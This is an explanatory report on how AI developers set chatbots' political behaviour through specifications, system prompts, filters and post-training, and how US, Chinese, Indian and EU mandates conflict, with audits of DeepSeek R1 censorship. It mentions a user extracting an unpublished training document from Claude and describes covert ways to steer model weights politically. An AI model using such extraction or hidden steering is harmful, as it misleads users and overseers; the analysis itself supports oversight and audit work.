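# How AI developers adapt model specifications to conflicting national ideological mandates

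## How a developer sets a chatbot's political behaviour

ChatGPT, Claude and similar chatbots answer questions about taxes, elections, wars and national history for users in many countries. The companies that develop them decide, within limits, whether the chatbot takes a side, which facts it includes and which subjects it declines. Governments increasingly want to influence these decisions. A mandate is a state's demand about the political or ideological content of an AI system's answers, and it may appear in a law, a court order, a licence condition or a purchase contract. Because states demand different things, a company that offers one product everywhere has to work out which parts it can alter for one country and what else changes when it does.

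### From the question to the answer

When a user asks a chatbot "Should taxes on the wealthy rise?", much of the answer depends on work that the developer finished months earlier. A language model consists of its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The first and largest training run uses an enormous collection of writing, which contains arguments for and against taxing the rich in whatever proportions people published them. A developer could alter the mix of that collection, but this is a slow and imprecise way to change one answer. After this run, the model also has no consistent way of replying, and might continue the tax question with three more questions.

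Post-training is further training that adjusts the model's weights to shape how it answers. One common method is reinforcement learning, which rewards the better answers the model produces. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has used this method since early 2024 to reward responses that better match a list of character traits. Some of these traits concern even-handedness, which means treating opposing political positions with equal quality, effort and willingness to engage. A developer that wanted a different answer to a tax question could reward replies that end in a recommendation. The new tendency would then appear in every product that uses those weights.

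The company has to decide what a good answer is before anyone can reward one. Many of those decisions go into a model specification, a document in which a developer states how it intends its models to behave. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) includes a sample answer to almost exactly this tax question. The answer gives the revenue and fairness arguments for higher taxes, then the opponents' worries about investment and capital flight, and ends on the trade-off without choosing a side. Rewriting that sample would not change what users see until OpenAI also changed the training or the instructions.

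A developer can steer a chatbot's political answers with a system prompt, which is text placed before the user's message that the user usually does not see. Changing it does not alter the model's weights, so a developer can do it within hours. For example, adding one line instructing the model to begin any answer on taxation with the government's published position would probably change its replies the same day. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can make a substantial difference to Claude's political answers but is "not a foolproof method". The model may also receive other text with the question, including the user's saved preferences, memories of earlier conversations and search results.

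Someone who reads only a chatbot's system prompt can miss most of what its developer wrote to shape it, because the developer may also have used other documents in training. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts how, in late 2025, Richard Weiss got the newly released Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values that appeared nowhere in its system prompt. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is more than 35,000 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), over ten times the length of the published system prompt for Opus 4.5.

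After the model generates an answer, separate software called an output filter may block or replace it before the user sees it. A filter triggered by the finance minister's name could replace a balanced paragraph on tax with a refusal, even though the model still produced the paragraph. OpenAI mentions a related measure, blocking specific requests, but places it outside the scope of the Model Spec. Readers therefore cannot tell from the specification what such software removes.

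### Intended and actual behaviour

A specification states how a model should behave, but developers need other methods to produce that behaviour. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". The Model Spec records the behaviour the company wants and omits most of how the company produces it. It is mainly for people, including employees, customers and policymakers, who need something definite to debate. OpenAI usually writes it to be zero to three months ahead of its models' current behaviour.

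OpenAI gives four reasons why its models fall short of the specification. Training may lag behind a revision. It may also accidentally teach something that contradicts the specification, which OpenAI treats as a serious bug. No training process covers every situation that real users create. Finally, a model may give the right outputs in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently when the situation changes. This last problem is particularly awkward for political questions, because a model could learn to treat the American tax debate in a balanced way and still handle a land reform dispute in another country badly, even though the same sentence of the specification covers both.

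In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tried to measure how often OpenAI's models comply with its Model Spec. They assembled 596 short test conversations covering 225 clauses of the spec, each with a note on what compliance would look like. GPT-5 Thinking scored each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a response passed if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%.

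These figures are good evidence that a gap exists, but weak evidence of its size on political topics. The set has fewer than three conversations per clause on average, so a model could score in the high eighties and still mishandle most political disputes. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, since they did not weight the cases by importance or frequency in real use, and the prompts are everyday requests with no attempt to trick the model. The comparison across generations is also flawed, because the older models were tested against a specification that OpenAI had revised after training them.

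OpenAI issued a reorganised Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company said that current models do not yet fully reflect the document and that it is exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Anthropic also warns in *Claude's Constitution* (2026) that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document's ideals.

A company can publish a sentence that satisfies a ministry without changing how its chatbot behaves. It can also use the prompt or training to change what the chatbot tells people about taxes, without editing the published specification.

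### Who can override whom

A model can receive conflicting instructions from several parties. OpenAI handles these conflicts with a ranking it calls the chain of command. Every instruction, whether from the Model Spec or a message in the conversation, has one of five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one.

In the Model Spec, a "developer" is a customer who builds an application on OpenAI's models through its API, the interface that other software uses to call a model. "Business customer" is a clearer name, since "developer" otherwise means the company that makes the model.

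| Level | Who can set instructions here | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only through the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | OpenAI, through the Model Spec, its policies or a system message | Root rules; a system message can also replace the Spec's own rules at this level |
| Developer | Business customers; OpenAI, through defaults in the Spec and sometimes in its own products | Root and system instructions; a customer can explicitly replace the defaults |
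| User | The person typing; OpenAI, through defaults in the Spec | Any higher instruction; users and customers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| Guideline | OpenAI, through the Model Spec | Any of the above, even by implication from the context |

If two messages at the same level conflict, the model should follow the later one. It should also ignore an instruction that conflicts with the evident purpose of a higher-level one, even if the higher-level one's wording would allow it. If two root rules conflict, the model should by default do nothing.

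Web pages, files, search results and quoted passages rank below all five levels and have no authority by default. If a search tool retrieves a ministry's guidance on how to describe its tax policy, the model should treat the guidance as information and not as an order, unless someone with authority in the conversation has told it otherwise.

The balanced answer on taxes comes from a user-level default of objectivity, which users and business customers can override. A user who asks for the case for higher taxes should get it. A business customer can set a viewpoint for everyone who uses its application. In OpenAI's example, a customer instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the correct reply to a question about it changes from a neutral survey to a plain "No" with reasons. OpenAI concedes that the end user may not know about the override. A think tank could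 do the same with taxes, although a root rule would still stop it from ordering messages designed to manipulate a particular demographic group.

A system message from OpenAI would in turn outrank the think tank's instructions, and the customer might not know the message existed. OpenAI has promised not to use such messages to compromise objectivity in its first-party products, such as ChatGPT, which it offers directly to consumers. Without that promise, the ranking would let OpenAI's system messages override objectivity, which sits three levels below root.

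Hints in the context can override a guideline, but only an explicit request can override a user-level default such as objectivity. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a case from the October 2026 version in which users who have told ChatGPT that they are convinced Democrats should still receive both sides' arguments about a US Supreme Court decision, unless they have explicitly asked for a partisan view.

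The order of the levels has changed little. The main revision came in September 2025, when, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company renamed the top level from "Platform" to "Root" and raised it above the system level, which had previously had equal authority. Since then, OpenAI has had to amend the document or its policies to lift a root rule, because a system message can no longer do so. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi compared the October 2026 text with its predecessor and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. He disliked OpenAI's increased emphasis on violations of applicable law in its explanation of what root rules are for.

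### Where a government comes in

Governments have no level of their own in this ranking. An official who opens ChatGPT has the same authority as any other user. A state that wants to change how a model run by OpenAI answers the tax question must go through someone who has a place in the ranking, or through a clause that OpenAI has written for that purpose.

Officials' most powerful route to changing the chatbot's political behaviour is through OpenAI itself, which can write root and system rules and retrain the model. The Model Spec lists maintaining the company's "license to operate" as a goal, by protecting it from legal and reputational harm. OpenAI therefore has a stated reason to consider credible legal threats when it writes these rules, even though no official can write them.

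A government can also be a business customer. A ministry that buys access to a model and builds a service for citizens may write developer-level instructions. It has the same latitude as a shop or newspaper and must follow the same root-level and system-level rules. Its instructions apply only to people who use that service.

The remaining route is a legal exception, a clause that lets local law override a specification that otherwise applies everywhere. The October 2025 Model Spec has a conditional exception of this kind at the system level. It gives a statute some influence over the model's answers, but only through a clause that OpenAI wrote and can change.

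All of this applies to models that OpenAI runs on its own computers. In August 2025 the company also released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone can download, run and customise. A government that has the weights can write its own system prompt and do its own post-training without asking OpenAI. The model then follows the chain of command only to the extent that the new training preserves that behaviour.

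A developer that receives a mandate has several options for the models it controls, and it can combine them. The quickest is to add instructions to the system prompt. Retraining takes longer and changes the model's weights. The developer can also rewrite its public specification, which changes the stated target for every country unless the text makes exceptions. It can build a national version, a model or product tuned separately for one country or its government, which leaves other users unaffected. Or it can leave the market or refuse the contract.

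## What governments require, and when two requirements conflict

A government that dislikes a chatbot's answer can ban a statement, require one, or tell the developer to stop taking sides. It can also demand to know how the developer produced the answer, without requiring a change to it.

The most familiar mandates ban certain content. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, prohibit output that incites separatism or undermines national unity, among other things. A Turkish court used similar powers in July 2025 to order a block on posts by Grok, xAI's chatbot. A developer can usually satisfy a ban by training the model to refuse or by filtering its output.

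When a government requires certain content, a developer cannot comply by having its model stay silent. The Chinese Measures also oblige providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. Governments seldom write the exact sentences they want into a statute and are more likely to raise them in commercial talks, as the United Arab Emirates reportedly has over its own version of ChatGPT.

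Required neutrality means that a developer must keep its own political judgments out of the model's answers. The main example is an American executive order of July 2025. Required disclosure means that a company must reveal how it trained, instructed or altered a model. Most of the guidance that implements the American order consists of disclosure duties, so one text can contain more than one kind of mandate.

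### The American rule for purchases

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July 2025. It directs federal agency heads to buy only those large language models whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles".

The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer prompts for facts or analysis truthfully, to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The ideological neutrality principle requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into outputs, unless the user prompted those judgments or can readily see them.

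The order has a political direction of its own. The only dogma it names is "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it defines to include concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Its three examples of biased AI all concern race or gender, including an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers. The exception for judgments that the user prompted probably allows a model to explain the research on unconscious bias to a federal employee who asks about it, but the order does not specify how much the model may add unasked.

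These requirements are conditions of federal purchase. The order states that the government should be "hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace", and nothing in it obliges ChatGPT to answer a private citizen in any particular way. A company that rejects the principles can still sell to everyone except the agencies that the order covers. The order may still affect products sold outside government. *In Bid to Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that the federal government is the world's largest purchaser of goods and services, so its terms can influence how companies develop products. If a developer sells the same model to everybody and retrains it to meet those terms, the changes will also reach private users.

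#### What vendors must disclose

The order gave the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises agencies' spending and management, 120 days to explain how agencies should apply the principles. OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), issued the guidance about three weeks late, on 11 December, as memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. The memorandum restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI", which remain in the order.

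Agencies must request four things from every vendor of a language model:

- an acceptable use policy, which separates appropriate from inappropriate uses;
- model, system or data cards, which are summaries of how the developer trained and tested the model and what risks it found;
- resources for users, such as tutorials;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for further information, including system prompts, the types of output that filters restrict, bias test results, and any training done outside the United States. One bias test that Vought mentions uses paired prompts on political topics, which would let an agency check whether a model treats matching requests from the left and the right the same way.

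The optional list also includes changes that a developer made to comply with a regulation "from a government other than the U.S. Federal Government". Under M-26-04, a vendor therefore has to disclose changes made for Chinese or EU regulations only if the agency asks. The wording also covers regulations made by U.S. states such as California, but not informal requests from a foreign ministry.

Agencies do not have to apply the memo to national security systems, though Vought encourages them to do so where practicable. They also need not apply it to models they obtain under a free, open-source licence, but they should check those models against the principles before using them. The memo does not cover AI that a contractor happens to use for its own administration.

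Agencies had to include the requirements in new contracts immediately and update their purchasing procedures by 11 March 2026. They need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and at the latest before using an option to extend one. The memo lapses in December 2027, two years after its date, unless the OMB director decides otherwise.

#### From the memo to a contract

A memo to agencies binds a vendor only once its terms appear in a contract. The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 writing a standard clause.

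The GSA's draft clause of 6 March would have required contractors to disclose whether they had configured a system to comply with "any non-US federal government or commercial compliance or regulatory framework", according to Mondaq's *AI For GSA Contractors* (2026). It would also have let the government test their systems for ideological neutrality without notice. A second draft, in June, was stricter on neutrality. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the March text asked for commercial efforts to ensure compliance with the principles, whereas the June text required contractors to ensure it. No company can guarantee that every sentence a model generates will comply.

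GSA then dropped the June requirement that models be neutral and free of ideological dogmas from its final clause, issued on 28 September. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) describes the replacement as a single obligation to use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity when a user wants facts or analysis. The clause applies only where a language model is a material feature of what the government is buying and will receive or produce government data.

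FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* reports that the government may still run automated tests for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend use of the model at any time. A contractor has seven days to report a change that materially increases biased output. If the government ends a contract for cause, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, up to a quarter of the value of the affected order.

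The final clause also requires a disclosure that M-26-04 had left to each agency. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* explains that contractors must state whether anyone has modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, so informal requests count. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers may add it to existing contracts. A contractor that only resells someone else's model may not know the answer, and Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) advises such firms to include a right to this information in their supplier agreements.

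The penalties are serious on paper. Vought told agencies to identify which requirements are material to payment, so they can terminate a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Crowell & Moring add that a vendor could face exclusion from federal contracts or liability under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money.

Enforcement was much weaker, at least in the first months. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that a coalition of civil society groups, including her own, had warned OMB that buying Grok violated the order. By March 2026 the administration had taken no action against xAI and was expanding Grok's use. Hickok also objects that vendors test their own models and usually receive users' complaints themselves. She is a party to the dispute over Grok, but the memo supports her on both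 points. It relies on vendors' own test results, and a general inbox run by the vendor satisfies its feedback requirement.

### Is "ideological neutrality" too vague to follow?

Suppose a federal analyst asks a model why Black and white Americans differ in average wealth. Mentioning systemic racism would use a concept that the order lists under DEI, but leaving it out would omit an explanation that many scholars defend, which could count as distorting the facts. One official could find a violation in the first answer and another in the second, and the vendor has no written guidance for deciding which official is right.

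Critics of the American rule raise this objection. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, called the requirement "unworkable" technically and contractually. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She fears that an official could label content ideological as a pretext for refusing to work with a company.

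Hickok's objection is technical. A language model generates its answers partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a fair answer one time and a slanted one the next. She also argues that models have no mechanism for determining what is true. That claim is too strong for systems that can search for sources and run calculations, but better fact-checking would not help much with the wealth question, because people disagree about which true statements belong in the answer.

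The main reply is that a vendor can comply through disclosure, without having to achieve neutrality. The order gives this some support, since it told OMB to let vendors meet the neutrality principle's transparency requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. Crowell & Moring read the resulting guidance similarly, as forbidding no particular model and only requiring agencies to obtain information. On this reading, OpenAI could give an agency some test results and the Model Spec, which makes objectivity the default. The agency would then decide whether it wants the product, and nobody would need to define neutrality for the whole government.

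Disclosure works well for the part of the principle that concerns what a developer deliberately did, because an agency can largely tell from a system prompt and a specification whether a company instructed its model to favour one party. It works less well for the model's answers. The order's disclosure provision covers only transparency about ideological judgments, so it does not excuse a vendor from the truth-seeking principle. Agencies must still determine whether a model complies, and they can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. A vendor that has published everything could still face an official who dislikes the wealth answer.

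The objection seems to have had merit, since GSA removed the neutrality duty from its final clause rather than define it more precisely. But contractors must still supply documents and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although the clause no longer lists those principles. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that an administration with a political agenda could still interpret even "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly. He still thought the shorter text leaves less room for political abuse.

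### China's values and test questions

The Chinese rules, known as the Interim Measures, apply to a different group: those who offer generative AI services to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a laboratory that builds a model there without offering it to the public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the Measures with six other government bodies.

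Article 4 imposes the duty to uphold core socialist values and lists the banned content. Besides separatism, the bans cover inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, and promoting terrorism or ethnic hatred. A service that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the regulator. In effect, a public chatbot needs approval before launch.

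"Core socialist values" is at least as vague as "ideological neutrality", but China addresses the vagueness with a test. In February 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published TC260-003, a technical document that lists 31 categories of risk and explains how to check a model against them. A provider must assemble three banks of questions, test the model on a sample from each, and reach a set score.

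| Questions | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions covering all the risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The limit on refusals matters most for a developer. The questions a model should not refuse must include some about China's political system, beliefs, history, national image and heroes. A company therefore cannot pass by blocking every sensitive subject, and its model has to give acceptable answers on many of them. As a result, the general duty to uphold certain values comes close to requiring specific content, even though no official has written out the answers.

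The document also requires reviewers to check at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96% of those items must be acceptable. Providers may not use a source if more than 5% of its material is illegal or harmful. In November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document and kept the same general approach.

The 90% pass mark applies only to the assessment. A model could pass with 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000, but passing does not make such answers permissible once the service is public. Under Article 14 of the Measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, correct the problem through steps such as further training of the model, and report it to the authorities. The Chinese rules therefore cover the model's weights as well as its answers, whereas a court order to block a post covers only the post.

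### India's advisory and the European duties

India's mandate began with an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot. In February 2024 a user asked it whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist, and it replied that critics had accused him of policies that some experts characterised as fascist. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister for information technology, said publicly that the answer violated Indian law.

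On 1 March the ministry issued an advisory telling platforms to make sure their AI models did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. It also told them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable models to Indian users. After protests from technology companies and investors, the ministry replaced the advisory on 15 March with one that dropped the permission requirement but kept the language on bias and elections and the requirement to label unreliable models.

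In the advisory, the government demanded neutrality and some disclosure, but the advisory's legal force was doubtful because it was not a statute. The incident behind it shows more clearly what the government wanted. A minister objected to a reply that reported an accusation against Modi and attributed it to experts, although a developer might consider such a reply balanced. The minister apparently understood neutrality towards Modi to exclude repeating the accusation in that form.

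The European Union regulates political content based on risk. Its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms and search engines, places its heaviest duties on services that the European Commission designates as very large, with a threshold of 45 million average monthly users in the Union. OpenAI reported an average of about 120 million for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to September 2025.

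A designated service must assess the systemic risks it creates, including negative effects on elections, civic discourse and fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. It must take reasonable measures against those risks, pay for independent audits, and publish reports on the results. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. These duties mainly concern process and disclosure. The Act does not prescribe what a chatbot says about a party or a war, though providers must remove some content that is illegal under European or national law once they know of it. A company could respond to an election risk by adding sources, directing users to official voting information, or having the model decline some questions.

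### When two mandates conflict

Two mandates conflict only when nothing the developer could do at a given level would satisfy both. An American agency may want a model's test results while the European Commission wants a report on election risks. These mandates differ but don't conflict, because one company can produce both.

Whether two mandates conflict depends largely on what kind they are. Two bans rarely conflict, because a model can obey both by declining to answer, though it is then of little use. A ban conflicts with required content when one state forbids what another requires. It conflicts with required neutrality when a fair answer would have to include the forbidden view. Two neutrality requirements can also conflict if governments disagree about what counts as neutral, as an Indian minister and an American agency might over Modi. Disclosure requirements conflict with other mandates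 mainly when another state wants secrecy.

It matters just as much where the developer has to satisfy both demands:

- **One answer.** A conflict exists if no single reply to a question could satisfy both states.
- **One set of weights.** A model can answer differently under different system prompts, so two incompatible answers do not prove a conflict here. One arises if the states demand incompatible training, or if prompts cannot produce both behaviours reliably.
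- **One public specification.** The developer has a conflict if it cannot truthfully describe both behaviours with the same published rule.
- **One company.** Here the clash survives even when the company keeps its products apart, because one state objects to what the company does for the other.

### "Is Taiwan a country?"

Taiwan has its own elected government, army and currency. The People's Republic of China has never governed Taiwan but claims it as part of its territory. About a dozen states, not including the United States, have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan.

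Neither the American order nor the Chinese Measures mentions Taiwan, so a developer has to work out what each would require. The Chinese Measures ban content that incites separatism or undermines national unity, and China's constitution describes Taiwan as part of the country's sacred territory. The American principles require answers to be accurate and objective and to acknowledge uncertainty frankly. Four possible answers would meet these requirements roughly as follows.

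| Answer | Under the American principles | Under the Chinese Measures |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, Taiwan is a country." | Doubtful, because it hides the dispute over recognition | Fails |
| "No, Taiwan is part of China." | Probably fails, because it presents one side's claim as settled fact | Passes |
| An account of Taiwan's self-government, Beijing's claim and the limited recognition | Passes | Probably fails, because it treats Taiwan's status as open |
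| A refusal to answer | Doubtful, because the user asked for factual information | May pass, if the provider can justify refusing the question |

Refusing to answer is the only response that might satisfy both requirements, but it would be a poor one. A federal analyst would get no information about a subject that matters to American policy. A refusal might also count against the provider in China, where the tests limit how often a model may decline questions about the country's geography and history. For practical purposes, the two requirements conflict even on a single answer.

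A developer can resolve that conflict by serving each country separately. The American principles apply to models that federal agencies buy, and the Chinese Measures apply to services for the public in mainland China. An ordinary user in Ohio falls under neither, and hardly anyone falls under both, so a developer that can tell the two groups apart can give each its own answer. The case is hypothetical for OpenAI and Anthropic, since neither offers its chatbot in mainland China, but a company that sold to both groups would face the conflict.

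Running separate services resolves the conflict over weights only if each service has its own weights. A company might train one model to pass the Chinese tests, then sell the same model to an American agency with a system prompt asking for a balanced account of Taiwan. The prompt might work most of the time. But the GSA clause covers how a contractor designs and trains a model as well as how it configures one, so the agency could ask why the company trained the model to do otherwise. The company would also have to disclose the changes it made for China. Two models, each with its own post-training, would avoid most of this, but the company would have to train and test both.

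A public specification is harder to divide, because anyone can read it. If a company publishes a rule that its models never present a contested political claim as settled, its Chinese product makes the rule false. The company creates this conflict by promising the same behaviour everywhere, since neither the American order nor the Chinese Measures dictate what a specification must contain. It can make the document accurate by limiting the promise to certain products or adding a legal exception. But American officials, who are expected under the order to rely on specifications as evidence of neutrality, will also be able to read the exception.

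Separate models for different countries help least with conflicts at the company level. The GSA clause requires disclosure about the model under contract, so it may not cover a separate Chinese model. But contractors must also, as far as possible, use systems protected against foreign government control, and a company with staff, revenue and a licence at stake in China may find it harder to persuade an American buyer that its systems have this protection. If a foreign ministry confidentially requested a change to a model that the company also sells to an American agency, the company would have to either reveal the request or breach the contract.

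## Changing the instructions or changing the trained model

A company that decides to give Chinese and American users different answers about Taiwan can write an instruction into the system prompt, put a filter between the model and the user, or retrain the model. A user might read the same sentence in all three cases, but the choice affects how fast the company can act, how easily outsiders can find out, which other answers change, and what happens once somebody downloads the weights.

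### How each method alters the answer

Suppose a model gives a balanced account of the dispute over Taiwan's status, and a regulator wants it to state that Taiwan is part of China.

A language model writes its answer one token at a time, calculating the probability of every possible next token from all the text so far, including the system prompt. With no instruction about Taiwan, "Taiwan has its own elected government" may be a likely opening. If the company adds "Describe Taiwan as part of China" to the system prompt, "Taiwan is part of China" becomes much more likely, because earlier training taught the model to follow instructions there. Deleting the line brings back the old answer in the next conversation.

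An output filter checks the model's finished answer, either by searching for listed words or by having another language model classify it, and replaces it with a stock message or an error if it finds a violation. A service can also check the user's question this way before the main model receives it. Filters can easily remove answers but cannot write good new ones, so the user would get an apology instead of the regulator's sentence unless someone had written that sentence in advance.

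Post-training changes the calculation itself. The simplest version is fine-tuning on preferred answers, which works as follows:

1. Staff collect questions about Taiwan and write the answer they want for each.
2. The training program gives the model a question and the beginning of the preferred answer, then checks what probability the model assigned to the correct next token.
3. It adds up the model's errors over the whole answer. The usual measure is loss = −Σ log p(next token | question and answer so far).
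4. For every weight, it calculates whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a small step in that direction.

The correct token adds about 3.0 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.05, but only about 0.1 if the probability was 0.9. After many rounds of training, the preferred answer becomes the likely one, and the model gives it without any instruction in the prompt.

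Developers can also train a model on comparisons. Reviewers choose the better of two answers to the same question, and training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the chosen one and less likely to give answers like the rejected one. If reviewers follow a ministry's guidance, this training will shift the model's weights towards the ministry's view, even if nobody writes down an approved answer.

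The weights that help produce a model's answers about Taiwan also help produce its answers about Hong Kong, Korean history and tax law, so each training step that improves the Taiwan answer slightly alters the others. Experiments would be needed to show whether anyone would notice.

### Practical differences

| | System prompt | Output filter | Post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours | Hours for a word list, longer for a classifier | Days to months, including tests |
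| Cost | Very low | Moderate, because every answer needs a check | High for a large model, low for a small one |
| Reversibility | Delete the line | Switch off the filter | Restore the old weights or retrain |
| Visibility to outsiders | Users can sometimes extract the text | Stock messages suggest a filter, but its rules stay hidden | Outsiders can only infer it from answers |
| Precision | Depends on how the model interprets the line | Good on exact words, poor on meaning | Can cover many wordings, but may affect other subjects |
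| Resistance to workarounds | Usually weak | Moderate, though users can rephrase | Varies, and the right prompt may defeat it |
| Survival when weights are released | None | None | Survives until someone trains it away |

A short instruction takes little effort to write, but it can have effects its writer didn't intend, as xAI found with Grok in 2025. Retraining a large model takes far more resources. The Chinese technology company Huawei used 1,000 of its own Ascend AI chips to produce a stricter version of DeepSeek's R1 model, according to Baptista of Reuters. Huawei claimed nearly 100% success in blocking common harmful content, in which it included politically sensitive material. The rate fell to 40% when users disguised their requests, according to The Standard. Both figures are Huawei's own, and it had no obvious reason to understate them.

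Under the American disclosure rules, a federal agency can ask a vendor for its system prompt and filter settings and read them. But nobody can find a political instruction by reading a model's billions of weights, so an agency that distrusts the vendor's account of its training has to question the model and compare its answers with other models' answers.

### What DeepSeek's app and its weights each refuse

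DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, runs a public chatbot and also gives away the weights of its models, so outsiders can tell the two methods apart. If the chatbot refuses a question that the downloaded model answers, the cause is something DeepSeek added around the model. If the downloaded model also refuses, at least part of the cause is in the weights.

In February 2025, the chatbot answered a question about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests with "Sorry, that's beyond my current scope. Let's talk about something else", according to Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025). This reply looks like a filter's stock message, so someone who tested only the app might have assumed that the downloaded model was unrestricted.

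In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) tested R1, which DeepSeek had released that January. They took 96 sensitive topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and gathered questions about them from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They discarded any question that one of three non-Chinese models flagged as unsafe, then kept only those that R1 censored. This left about 10,030 prompts.

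The researchers chose the prompts in that collection because R1 censored them, so its size does not show how often R1 censors. In a second test, which gives a better idea, GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions on each of the 96 topics. R1 censored all 30 questions on 66 topics and more than 90% of them on 86 topics.

Only 2.7% of the responses in the original collection were outright refusals. In the other 97.3%, R1 skipped the reasoning it normally writes out and gave a ready-made answer favourable to China. Asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has always been "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory". Training had led R1 to supply the approved text, which a filter does badly. The pattern also fits the Chinese tests, which a model fails if it refuses too many questions about the country's politics and history, but it does not prove that DeepSeek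 trained R1 with those tests in mind.

DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model that contributed to R1's training, censored about 13% of the same prompts. This suggests that much of R1's censorship came from later training, though the comparison favours V3 because the researchers had picked prompts that trigger censorship in R1. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another Chinese reasoning model, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 prompts when the researchers ran it themselves, but was much stricter on its official website. Alibaba apparently left the weights largely unchanged and added its restrictions outside the model, though Naseh and colleagues could not see how the website applied them.

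Training did not make DeepSeek's R1 censor consistently either. When the researchers translated the prompts, R1 censored 99.6% of them in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. When they asked it to summarise or translate sensitive articles, they found no censorship. A regulator who tested R1 with direct questions in Chinese would have seen much more censorship than someone who asked the questions in Farsi or used R1 to translate articles.

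### Refusals and omissions at other companies

Most companies do not let outsiders make the comparison that DeepSeek allows. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) instead used the form of a model's refusals to try to infer how it had been restricted. They asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures, in up to six languages. They attributed error messages and stock replies to filters, and refusals in varied wording to training.

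Refusals made up 3.3% of about 156,000 responses. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often in Russian and about people born in Russia, often with stock replies. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others. Google's Gemini also uses safety filters. At their default settings, it refused most often about people from the United States and other developed countries, mainly through error messages.

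This inference is reasonable but can be wrong. R1 also produces refusals that read like stock messages when run from downloaded weights, so repeated wording does not prove that a refusal came from a filter. A varied refusal may only mean that the model has no information about the person. Noels and colleagues recognise that they usually cannot establish intent, and use "censorship" without implying that it was deliberate.

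They also looked for omissions, which users are less likely to notice. They counted an omission when a description left out something that at least 80% of the models mentioned, such as a war crimes accusation against a politician. Baidu's chatbot Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but had a high omission rate, so an audit that counted only refusals would have made it look fairly open.

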